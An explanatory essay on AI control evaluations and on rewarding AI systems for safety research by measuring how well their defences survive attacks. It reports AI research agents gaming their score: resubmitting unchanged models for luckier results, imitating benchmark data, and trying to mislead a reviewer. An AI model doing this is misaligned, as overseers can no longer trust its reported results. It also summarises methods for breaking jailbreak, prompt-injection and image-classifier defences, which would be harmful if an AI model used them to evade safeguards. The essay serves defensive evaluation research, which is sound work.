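# How AI control evaluations strengthen the attacker, and whether rewards for safety research can require the same

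## Control evaluations, strong attackers and rewards for safety research

A control evaluation tests whether the safety measures around an AI system would prevent harm even if the system were trying to cause it. Researchers run it as a contest between a team that builds the safety measures and a team that attacks them, with rules that deliberately favour the attackers. The design dates from 2023 and was first used to judge whether a company could safely deploy an AI system it did not trust. It may also be useful in a newer setting, where AI systems do safety research and somebody has to decide how good their results are.

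### Safety research for a score

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and AI systems now do some of it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes, then argues against, an ambitious plan to build agents that can do empirical alignment work, rely on them for more and more of the research, and hand over primary responsibility once they outperform humans at every relevant task. Existing systems are more limited in scope. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known failures and ranked the training methods the agents proposed by their benchmark scores.

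*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that repairs a language model in rounds. Several attack programs first try to draw unsafe answers from the current model, and the system collects the attempts that succeed. It then tests ways of retraining the model on those attempts, with an AI agent guiding the proposals. The first tests use a small budget, and the promising methods get a full training run. The retrained model with the largest safety gain becomes the target of the next round, provided that it still follows instructions and has not become much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

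The safety gain is a plain subtraction:

safety gain = attack success rate of the current model − attack success rate of the retrained model

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack achieves its goal. If attacks succeeded on 30 of 100 test requests before retraining and on 12 afterwards, the rate would have fallen by 18 percentage points.

Here the score selects the best of several finished pieces of work. A score can also be used to train the AI researcher itself. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained a model to reproduce figures from machine-learning papers. A second AI system scored each attempt from 0 to 1 on five criteria, and the average was the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored behaviour more frequent. They studied machine learning in general, not safety,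 but the same training could work on any research that a judge can score. The word *reward* covers both the score that trains an AI researcher and the score that selects its work.

Either way, the grade matters a great deal. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran a team of AI agents on an alignment problem with a measurable outcome, and came to think that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Much of the research being graded produces *defences*, which are safety measures that an attack can test, such as a trained model, a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or a monitor that watches what an AI system does. The natural way to grade a defence is to attack it and count how many attacks succeed.

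But the count depends on the attacker as well as the defence. Zheng and colleagues tested their four repaired models in several ways, including two very different ones. One test used WildJailbreak, a public collection of adversarial requests whose training portion had supplied the raw material for the repairs. Another used X-Teaming, an attack method that played no part in the training, in which several AI agents coordinate and adjust their approach during a conversation.

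| Model after repair | Attack success rate, WildJailbreak | Attack success rate, X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.45% | 16.98% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2.60% | 27.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.70% | 37.74% |
| Safin-1 | 0.35% | 43.40% |

The repairs also helped on the harder test, cutting the average attack success rate under X-Teaming from 86.01% to 31.45%. But Safin-1 looks like the safest of the four on one test and the least safe on the other. The two tests may differ in the content of their requests as well as the method of attack, and each figure comes from a single run, so attacker strength may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still large enough that a low attack success rate means little unless the reader knows which attacker was used.

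Many published grades come from the easier kind of test. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent will read. It notes that most of these defences are tested only against the fixed, hand-written attacks that come with public benchmarks, and that their developers summarise the results as a single attack success rate.

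### The locksmith with the drawings

A lock maker can test a new lock by hiring a locksmith, handing over the drawings and paying for an afternoon of honest effort to open it. If the locksmith fails, the maker has better evidence that the lock is good than a month on a front door without a break-in would provide.

Safes go through a test much like this. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes the test for a common burglary rating, in which two technicians attack the door, guided by the manufacturer's drawings and engineering specifications. The clock runs only while they are using their tools. The safe passes if, after 15 minutes, they have neither opened the door nor made a hole of six square inches.

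In security work, the technicians would be called a *red team* and the safe's designers a *blue team*. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation, and the blue team as the group that defends against it. AI researchers use the terms a little more loosely. The red team is whoever attacks a safety measure, the blue team is whoever builds it, and either may consist of people or AI systems.

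An *affordance* is anything the rules let a team know, use or do, such as the drawings, the drill and the 15 minutes. How much a failed attack can prove depends on the team's affordances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, since flaws often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources.

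An assumption is *conservative* if any error in it can only make the defence look worse than it is. Most burglars have no drawings of the safe, so a test that supplies them may fail a safe that would have been good enough for most houses, but the drawings cannot make a bad safe pass. The maker bears the expense of rejected designs and extra steel before anybody relies on the safe.

### What the red team gets

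In a control evaluation, the imagined attacker is the AI system that the safety measures are meant to constrain. A company might want the system's help with programming, for example, but be unsure whether it has goals of its own. The red team plays the part of that system and acts as it might in the worst case.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, explain why the red team that stands in for the AI system has to be strong. (By scheming, they mean an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend.) The blue team argues that its measures would hold, the red team argues and tries to demonstrate that they would not, and a judge keeps the contest fair. If the red team fails, the blue team would like to conclude that the AI system would fail as well. That follows only if the red team is better at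 defeating the measures than the AI system is. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to prove this, but they think it plausible for now, because a red team can learn from a failed attempt and try again, while an AI system would probably get caught. The red team can also use information and tools that the AI system lacks, and get help from weaker AI systems that its members trust.

Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* describes and defends the three kinds of advantage that the rules give the attacker. Redwood Research helped develop control evaluations.

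One of the red team's advantages is that it knows exactly which safety measures are in place and a good deal about the kind of work the AI system will receive. Similarly, cryptographers have long assumed in their designs that the enemy knows the system.

The rules also give the red team freedom to prepare. It produces an *attack policy*, meaning the model, prompt or program that generates the attacks. The team may spend a long time planning, rehearse against parts of the defence, revise the plan, and train a model specifically to carry it out. An AI system in real use would seldom get to practise like this.

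The remaining advantage is that nobody has to estimate how likely the AI system is to want to do harm. The evaluation assumes that it does, and that it keeps trying to get around its safeguards. Likewise, the lock maker does not need to know how many burglars live in the neighbourhood, because the locksmith has taken the job of breaking in. A bad result therefore means that the safeguards would not have been enough if the AI system had bad intentions, but it is no evidence that the system has them.

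### What the red team does not get

The red team may study the general distribution of tasks in as much detail as it likes, but it never sees the specific inputs used in the evaluation. The attack policy first encounters these during the evaluation, so it has to produce each attack itself, for inputs the red team could not prepare for individually.

Without that restriction, a red team could see the test cases and take as long as it needed to work out the best attack on each one, and the attack policy would only have to reproduce those attacks. The result would reflect the red team's ingenuity and show very little about what an AI system could do on its own.

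The same restriction prevents every defence from failing automatically. Some action could probably get past almost any set of safeguards. Redwood Research measures how often the attack policy finds such an action, rather than counting its existence as failure. That frequency is a cautious estimate of the risk, and the blue team tries to reduce it. The assumptions are pessimistic about the attacker's knowledge, goals and planning ability, but the attacker's skill in carrying out the plan is measured. Redwood Research acknowledges that the pessimism needs a limit, because someone who assumes the worst about everything cannot plan.

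### The case for harsh rules, and its proponents' doubts

Redwood Research gives two main reasons for making the harsh assumptions. First, each could plausibly be true. An AI system may well know a good deal about the organisation it works for, as employees do. Second, an assumption that proves false does not reduce safety, because safeguards that hold against a well-informed and cunning AI system will also hold against a less informed and less cunning one.

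The other reason is that the assumptions make safety measures simpler to develop and evaluate. Some properties of an AI system are very hard to test, such as how much it has worked out about its surroundings or how well it can plan without showing its reasoning. Training a model to display such an ability may teach it the ability. If evaluators assume the worst plausible values for these properties, they don't need to measure them, and are left with the more ordinary question of whether a given plan of attack succeeds.

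Fixed assumptions also leave less room for misleading arguments, whether deliberate or accidental. If a developer is allowed to argue that its AI system is too ignorant or too disorganised to be dangerous, it can choose from many weak experiments, some of which will look reassuring by chance. A regulator could instead require every developer to follow one procedure, with the doubtful assumptions already fixed against the developer.

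The same Redwood Research post also raises doubts. The earliest AI systems capable of catastrophe may not be competent or coherent enough to fit the assumptions, in which case the evaluation assumes a stronger attacker than the first real one. Partly for this reason, the post favors making the harsh assumptions in only about half of control research. Its author had also become less enthusiastic over the preceding year, mostly because AI companies regard the standard as too costly and seemed unlikely to accept it. If AI surpasses human capabilities within five years of the post, the author thinks it more than 50% likely that no leading company will have plans that demonstrably keep the risk of catastrophe below 1% a year.

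That second doubt is about what companies will tolerate when they deploy an AI system, whereas whoever sets a reward for research also sets the test and can make it as harsh as the budget allows. Evaluations outside control can also deliberately favour the attacker. In the comments on *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* on the web forum LessWrong, one reader suggested separating "conservative evaluations" from control evaluations because the former have a broader scope. Defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to set aside its safety training) and against prompt injection are obvious candidates for such evaluations, although the attacker there is usually a person and the defence protects the model.

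For human teams, Balesni and colleagues suggest tying part of the red team's pay to the flaws it finds, with more money for bigger flaws, and part of the blue team's pay to how few rounds it needs before the red team runs out of attacks. They call the right balance of incentives an open problem. An AI system rewarded for building defences is also a blue team, and it can produce too much for people to test. The agents that Chen and colleagues ran proposed 1,601 methods, far more than any group of human attackers could study one at a time. Can the reward for such a system still require a red team that knows the defence, has trained against it and intends to do harm, so that the system gets no reward for a defence that has survived only weak attacks?

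## Why a reward for surviving attacks favours weak attacks

An AI system rewarded for building defences that survive attacks can raise its score by building better defences or by facing weaker attacks.

### Measured and true robustness

Any comparison of defences needs a rule about which attacks count. The rule might let the attacker change each pixel of an image slightly, or send a chatbot up to a hundred messages. Within that rule, the true robustness of a defence depends on the best attack that exists, whether or not anybody has found it:

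true robustness = 1 − success rate of the best possible attack

No test can try every attack, so a test reports something else:

measured robustness = 1 − success rate of the best attack tried

The attacks that somebody tried are a subset of the possible ones, so the best of them can at most equal the best possible attack. On the same test cases, then, measured robustness is never lower than true robustness. The difference is the success that the attackers missed:

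gap = measured robustness − true robustness

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) worked this out for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They defined a model's "obscurity" to a given attacker as the gap between the mistakes the model makes and those the attacker finds. Measurement errors average out in an ordinary accuracy test, but the mistakes a weak attacker misses can only make the defence look stronger than it is, and adding more test cases does not correct this.

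A researcher can widen the gap without meaning to deceive anyone. A researcher who also runs the attacks can do so by stopping early, keeping the default settings or deciding that a stronger attack would cost too much. If somebody else supplies the attacks, the researcher can still try many designs and keep the ones on which those attacks happen to fail. The researcher earns the same reward for these gains as for real improvements.

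### A bad defence beats a better one

Take two defences, A and B, and a reward equal to measured robustness.

| Defence | Success of best possible attack | Success of weak attacks | True robustness | Measured robustness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B | 90% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

With weak attacks, the reward picks B, even though a capable attacker would get past B nine times in ten. The ranking is wrong because weak attacks overstate B's score by 0.55 more than they overstate A's, which is larger than A's real lead of 0.30. If they had overstated both scores by 0.30, A would have scored 0.70 and B 0.40, and the reward would have picked A.

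An imperfect attacker can still correct this ranking. Suppose a better attacker closes the same fraction of the gap between the weak attacks and the best possible attack on both defences. The defences tie when that fraction is about 45%, with attacks succeeding 44% of the time on each, and A wins beyond that point. An attacker can therefore be strong enough to rank the defences correctly but too weak to show how safe the winner is.

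### The best of many

An AI system can submit hundreds of defences, and choosing the one with the top score makes the problem worse. Similarly, when bidders in an auction have to guess what something is worth, the winner has often guessed too high. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), which models selection steps of this kind, cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

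Test scores depend partly on luck, and the top score tends to owe more to luck than the rest. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions and kept any rewrite that scored better on a small set of questions. They then tested the final instructions on 600 other questions. When 16 questions were used to choose the rewrites, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than on the 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

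Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gain. This corrects for luck, which does not carry over to new questions. But a gap left by a weak attacker is part of the defence, so it recurs on any new test cases that the same attacker attacks.

Their model of luck also describes the gap, with a change of labels. Suppose that across many submissions true robustness varies with standard deviation *r* and the gap with standard deviation *g*, that the two are independent, and that both follow a bell curve. The best measured score among *K* submissions then exceeds the average by

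lead of the winner = κ × √(*r*² + *g*²)

where κ is about 1.03 for four submissions and 1.77 for sixteen. A share *g*² / (*r*² + *g*²) of that lead comes from the gap. If *r* is 0.05 and *g* is 0.15, the best of sixteen submissions leads the average by 0.28, of which 0.25 is gap and 0.03 is real.

In that case the winner is still slightly better than a typical submission. But the gap may depend on quality. In the example with A and B, the worse defence also hid its faults better. If this pattern is strong enough across the whole field, the winner will tend to be worse than a random submission, and adding more submissions will make it worse still. *Decision System Engineering* states the general rule that when candidates' scores carry different biases, selection picks the winner partly for its bias.

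### Broken image defences

Human researchers ran into this problem long before AI systems did any research. Much of the evidence comes from work on *adversarial examples*, images that a classifier mislabels after changes so slight that a person would hardly notice them. The usual attack uses the gradient to calculate which small change to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error, makes that change and repeats. Researchers report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

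*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with evidence that they withstood an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, for example by adding randomness or a processing step with no usable slope. The standard attack, which follows the gradient, therefore failed to find misleading images that still existed. Athalye and colleagues wrote attacks that worked around this problem and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

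One of the seven, thermometer encoding, rewrites the brightness of each pixel as a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked images, and measured 80% accuracy under their own attack. The new attack cut that to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding still classifies just under half of the images correctly, so the encoding, which had seemed to improve the classifier, made it worse. Athalye and colleagues explain that the model was trained against a weak attack, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one. The weak attack therefore harmed the defence itself as well as the measurement of its accuracy.

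Careful testing made a defence look weaker by comparison. The paper on cascade adversarial training, another of the nine defences, reported 16% accuracy under a strong attack, with image changes only half as large as those in the thermometer test. The defence was modest, but its figure held up, as did only one other of the nine. A reward based on the published figures would have ranked it far below thermometer encoding. The paper on a third defence, which resized and padded images at random, dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran a stronger attack and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

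They also suggest an easy way to narrow the gap, by counting an image as lost if any of the attacks tried succeeds on it. If two attacks each fool a classifier on a different 30 of 100 images, measured robustness is 0.70 under either attack alone and 0.40 when the two are counted together.

In the same year, Uesato and colleagues found a real pair much like A and B. PixelDefend cleans up an image with a generative model before the classifier sees it. In their reproduction, the classifier still labelled 75% of images correctly under the strongest attack PixelDefend's designers had considered, against 47% for adversarial training. The cleaning procedure is so long that it leaves no usable gradient, so Uesato and colleagues estimated the gradient by making small random changes and watching the output. Under this attack PixelDefend fell to about 10%, while adversarial training stayed at 47%.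 The 75% depends on the test conditions Uesato and colleagues chose. Athalye and colleagues give the designers' own claim as 46%, which would have put the two defences level under the weaker attack instead of putting the worse one clearly ahead.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) gave advice on better testing and observed that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect". Testing did improve. Almost nobody tested a defence with an *adaptive attack* (one designed or tuned against that particular defence) in 2017, but nearly everybody did by 2020.

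In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from three major conferences and got past every one. Most of the defences added no robustness, and the attacks needed no new techniques. In the original tests, designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues do not suggest that anybody cheated, and they allow that some of the ideas may still have merit. The designers knew they were supposed to attack their own work and tried to, but their attacks were too weak. A reward that required only an adaptive attack would have paid all or nearly all of them.

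*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which image defences are proposed and then broken, and finds none yet that is practical, scalable and provably sound. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking twelve defences for language models.

### The same error in 2026

Privacy researchers have repeated the mistake with a different kind of attack. In *model inversion*, an attacker with full access to a face-recognition model tries to reconstruct recognisable faces of people in its training photographs. Defences are meant to prevent this. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) noticed in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that designers usually tested their defences against one published attack at its published settings, even when the defence interfered with the calculations the attack depends on.

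They kept the models unchanged and made two simple changes to the attack, using a different measure of progress and steps ten times as large. On a standard set of faces, measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. The increases were largest for the defences with the strongest reported privacy. For four of the defences, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the right person changed as follows.

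| Defence | Leakage, standard attack | Leakage, strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3% | 49.2% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% |

NegLS goes from the best of the four to the worst. The second column is a lower limit on the true leakage, since a better attack may exist. The measured leakage also depends on which classifier does the recognising. For one model, replacing that classifier raised the figure from 43.0% to 90.1% on the same pictures. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) finds that audits of formal privacy guarantees, another branch of privacy research, also often rely on weak attacks.

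A defence's apparent benefit can disappear entirely under a stronger attack. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer defence for AI systems that look up documents before answering, where an attacker may have planted false ones. The defence cut the success rate of a published attack from 79% to 1%. When they changed only the formatting of the planted documents, the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a system with no defence. Mohanty and colleagues published both results, but if they had been rewarded for the first, they would have done better to stop testing after it.

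### Ten failures and one score

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, a successor to the experiment that Wen and colleagues ran with a team of agents, shows in detail how AI researchers work for a score. The fullest account is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. The ten failures were:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
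- compliance with jailbreaks
- obedience to prompt injections
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train a small open model and wrote a short paper on it before there were any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents could build on each other's results through a shared forum and leaderboard.

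Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks. On each one the evaluator worked out how much of the *headroom*, the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1, the training had closed:

headroom closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.70 would have closed half the gap to 1.00. The evaluator combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* results together and takes the *n*th root, so an agent could not get a good score by neglecting the hardest benchmark. Results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and a single benchmark with no improvement makes the combined score zero.

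As further safeguards, Chen and colleagues never showed the agents the test questions, and gave each failure a hidden benchmark that didn't count towards the agents' score. They disqualified models that became significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, though at these sample sizes the check could miss a drop of ten points. They also ran open-ended audits of the best methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario, talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns, and rates its worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

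Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the audits showed improvement for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the headroom in the audits, compared with 72% for the released model.

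The agents also beat the proposals of 28 experienced human researchers, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas. They add that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

Some agents exploited that bias. A monitor read the record of every attempt, including the agents' reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was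 a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 as a best method, but they caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Where the attacks came from

Cheating is a small part of the problem if an honest agent can score well against weak attacks. This matters most for jailbreaks and prompt injection, because a real attacker would adapt to the defence.

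| Failure | Scored benchmarks | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench; two sets of attacks from JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection; two sets of attacks from Tensor Trust | InjecAgent |

The scored attacks come from existing benchmarks. The jailbreaks vary, including strings of characters added to a request, role-play and reworded requests, and Tensor Trust takes its attacks from an online game. But Chen and colleagues call the benchmarks static. They do not say how they obtained the added strings for HarmBench, and the main text and appendices do not describe anyone training or tuning an attack against a newly trained model. A perfect score on these suites would mean only that no attack in the collection worked.

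An experiment in the appendices shows that such a score can rise with little or no gain in general resistance. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with Open-Prompt-Injection as its only scored benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it did worse than no training. Three more teams did the same for jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, and trained and scored 453 methods in total. All three made progress on their own benchmark, but their best methods' average change on the others was close to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should work on as many benchmarks as possible. This makes it harder to specialise in one collection of attacks, though every collection still predates the defence.

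The audits are the closest the study comes to an attacker that can respond. For jailbreaks, the auditing model has to invent a new framing for a harmful request, so the trained model cannot have learned that framing from a benchmark. This is good evidence that the training did more than block familiar prompts. On prompt injection, the winning method lowered the average audit rating from the untrained model's 8.7 to 2.1, where lower is safer.

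But a method from the middle of the leaderboard had already reached 2.5. On deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. The auditor therefore detected little or no improvement between the middle of the leaderboard and the top. This would be expected if the highest scores owed much to luck or to weaknesses in the tests, but Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures and leave the explanation open.

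The auditor also had less information than it could have had. Every method came with a short paper describing its training objective and data. The audit instructions name the failure and call for a new scenario, but Chen and colleagues do not describe giving the auditor that paper.

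## Giving the attacker knowledge of the defence

A cryptographer would have given the auditor that paper, on the same assumption that control evaluations make: the enemy knows the system.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The idea goes back to Kerckhoffs (1883), whose *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "the system" he meant everything except the key, such as the tables, code books and machines. The key stays secret, and the correspondents must be able to change it whenever they like. Kerckhoffs argued that an army that has to hide the system cannot give it to many people, because any battle in which one of them takes part could expose it, even without treachery.

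Petitcolas (2023) generalises this in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*: any secret in a security system is a point where the system could fail, so a designer should keep secrets to a minimum and make them easy to replace.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave the principle a mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He assumed that the enemy knows every encryption the system can perform and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender drew. He expected some readers to call this unrealistic and gave two answers. First, the assumption is less demanding than it looks, because if the enemy is unsure which of three ciphers the sender uses, the choice of cipher can count as part of the key. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe", and also realistic, since users must expect the enemy to discover their system eventually.

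A defence that depends on secrecy may work well for years, but it is hard to certify. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time when the attacker does not know how the defence works, and 95% of the time when the attacker does. If *q* is the probability that the attacker knows, then

overall success rate = 5% × (1 − *q*) + 95% × *q*

The rate is 14% if *q* is 10%, and 50% if *q* is 50%. A tester can measure the 5% and the 95% by attacking the defence, but not *q*, which depends on leaks, departing staff and the attackers' patience. Because *q* also tends to rise over time, even a correct estimate goes out of date.

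### What the attacker can see

Studies of language models usually describe an attacker by access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* distinguishes three levels:

- **Full access.** The attacker has the model's weights, can watch its internal states, and can compute how any small change to the input would affect the output.
- **Output probabilities.** The attacker can send any input and see the scores the model gives to possible next words, but cannot look inside.
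- **Outputs only.** The attacker can send any input but sees only the finished text.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from its access to the model. Someone who sees only the model's finished text may have read a paper explaining the filter in front of it, while someone with a copy of the weights may not know that there is a filter. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the model, sorts attackers by this knowledge. The weakest attacker does not know that a defence exists. A stronger one knows that something is altering the prompts but not the rule it follows, and the strongest knows the rule and can tune attacks against it. The experiments used fixed attacks, so they tested only the weakest attacker, and *AlcaTRAz* explicitly claims no robustness against the strongest.

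### Why the order of moves matters

An attacker who knows the defence can choose an attack that targets its weaknesses. Suppose there are two defences and two attacks. Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts that the defence stops.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Defence 2 | 10% | 90% |

If the test always uses attack 1, an AI researcher can submit defence 1 and score 90%. If the attacker sees the submission first, it will use attack 2 against defence 1 and attack 1 against defence 2, so neither defence can score more than 10%. The defences are the same in both tests, so the 80-point difference comes entirely from letting the attacker choose after seeing the defence.

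The same holds for any number of defences and attacks. Write *h*(*d*, *a*) for the share of attempts that defence *d* stops when the attacker uses attack *a*. Then

max over *d* of [min over *a* of *h*(*d*, *a*)] ≤ min over *a* of [max over *d* of *h*(*d*, *a*)]

The left side is the best the defender can do when the attacker moves second, which is 10% in the example. The right side is the best the defender can do when the attacker has to commit first, which is 90%. The left can never exceed the right because, for any defence and any attack, the defence's worst result is no better than its result against that attack, which is no better than the best result any defence gets against it. This includes the defence with the best worst case, which gives the left side, and the attack against which the best possible result is lowest, which gives the right. A benchmark with one fixed attack can be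 even easier for the defender, because its attack need not be that one.

The defender can recover some of the loss by randomising. Suppose the defender uses defence 1 with probability *p* and defence 2 otherwise, and the attacker knows *p* but not which defence was chosen. The defender then stops 0.1 + 0.8*p* of attempts with attack 1 and 0.9 − 0.8*p* of attempts with attack 2. At *p* = 0.5 the defender stops 50% of either attack, and any other value gives one of the attacks a better than 50% chance of success. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that when both sides have finitely many options and may randomise, it doesn't matter who commits first. Shannon compared his own assumption to this kind of game, in which the opponent finds out the strategy but not the particular random choice.

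The 50% applies to a single attempt. An attacker who can make ten attempts, each against a fresh draw, has a 99.9% chance of getting through at least once. Randomising also has to disturb something the attack relies on. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) studies attacks on tokenizers, which split text into the pieces that a language model reads. The attacker inspects the tokenizer's vocabulary to work out whether a particular dataset helped to build it. One defence randomises the order in which the tokenizer learns to join short pieces into longer ones. But the attack relies on which rare pieces are in the vocabulary, and the best-informed attack scored 0.710 to 0.712 across the amounts of randomness tested, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

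### Twelve defences

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four families of attack, all built on the same loop of proposing attacks, scoring them and revising the most promising ones.

Gradient attacks use the model's internals to calculate which words to change. Reinforcement-learning attacks train a language model to write better attacks. In search attacks, a language model revises earlier attempts based on their results, with up to 800 queries to the target. The fourth family was human attacks, which came from an online contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes.

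The automated attackers often had a good deal of information about their targets. The model behind the reinforcement-learning attacks received the methods section of the paper describing each defence. When the search attack faced a filter, it received the filter's verdict and confidence score.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | over 95% |
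| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned on known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model behind an agent against prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 90% |
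| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a secret key to check whether text has hijacked a model | over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's designers, for example, reported 2% on a public benchmark of fixed attacks. The rates in the table come from different tests and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The four filters were protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figure for Data Sentinel is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task.

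The contestants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%. The contestants didn't know whether a defence was in place, so their success owes more to their numbers, ingenuity and live feedback than to knowledge of the defence.

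A defence can fail this test and still be useful. In one pair of contest challenges on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. Results also depend on the underlying model. With no added defence, the search attack succeeded every time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, and Spotlighting cut the GPT-5 Mini rate to 47%. The researchers left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would necessarily have failed in most of their scenarios. Those defences suit only a limited set of tasks, but they show that a defence can work even when the attacker understands it.

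Models have become much harder to fool since then, at least with old attacks. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks from a public human contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then built an attacker that could see its target's responses and revise its attempts. Its strongest versions still succeeded reliably, even against models that had looked robust. The attacks in their test tried to trigger unrelated but harmless actions, which a model may be more willing to take than dangerous ones. Their attacker was also more capable than earlier ones, so the result doesn't isolate the value of moving second.

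### Knowledge and effort

*The Attacker Moves Second* has a similar problem. Its attackers usually had both more information and far more compute than those in the original papers, and most of its figures don't show how much each advantage contributed. MELON is a partial exception. Its results with Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model were as follows.

| Attack on MELON | Success rate |
|---|---|
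| Fixed attack from the benchmark | 23% |
| Search without knowledge of MELON | 76% |
| Search with full knowledge of MELON | 95% |

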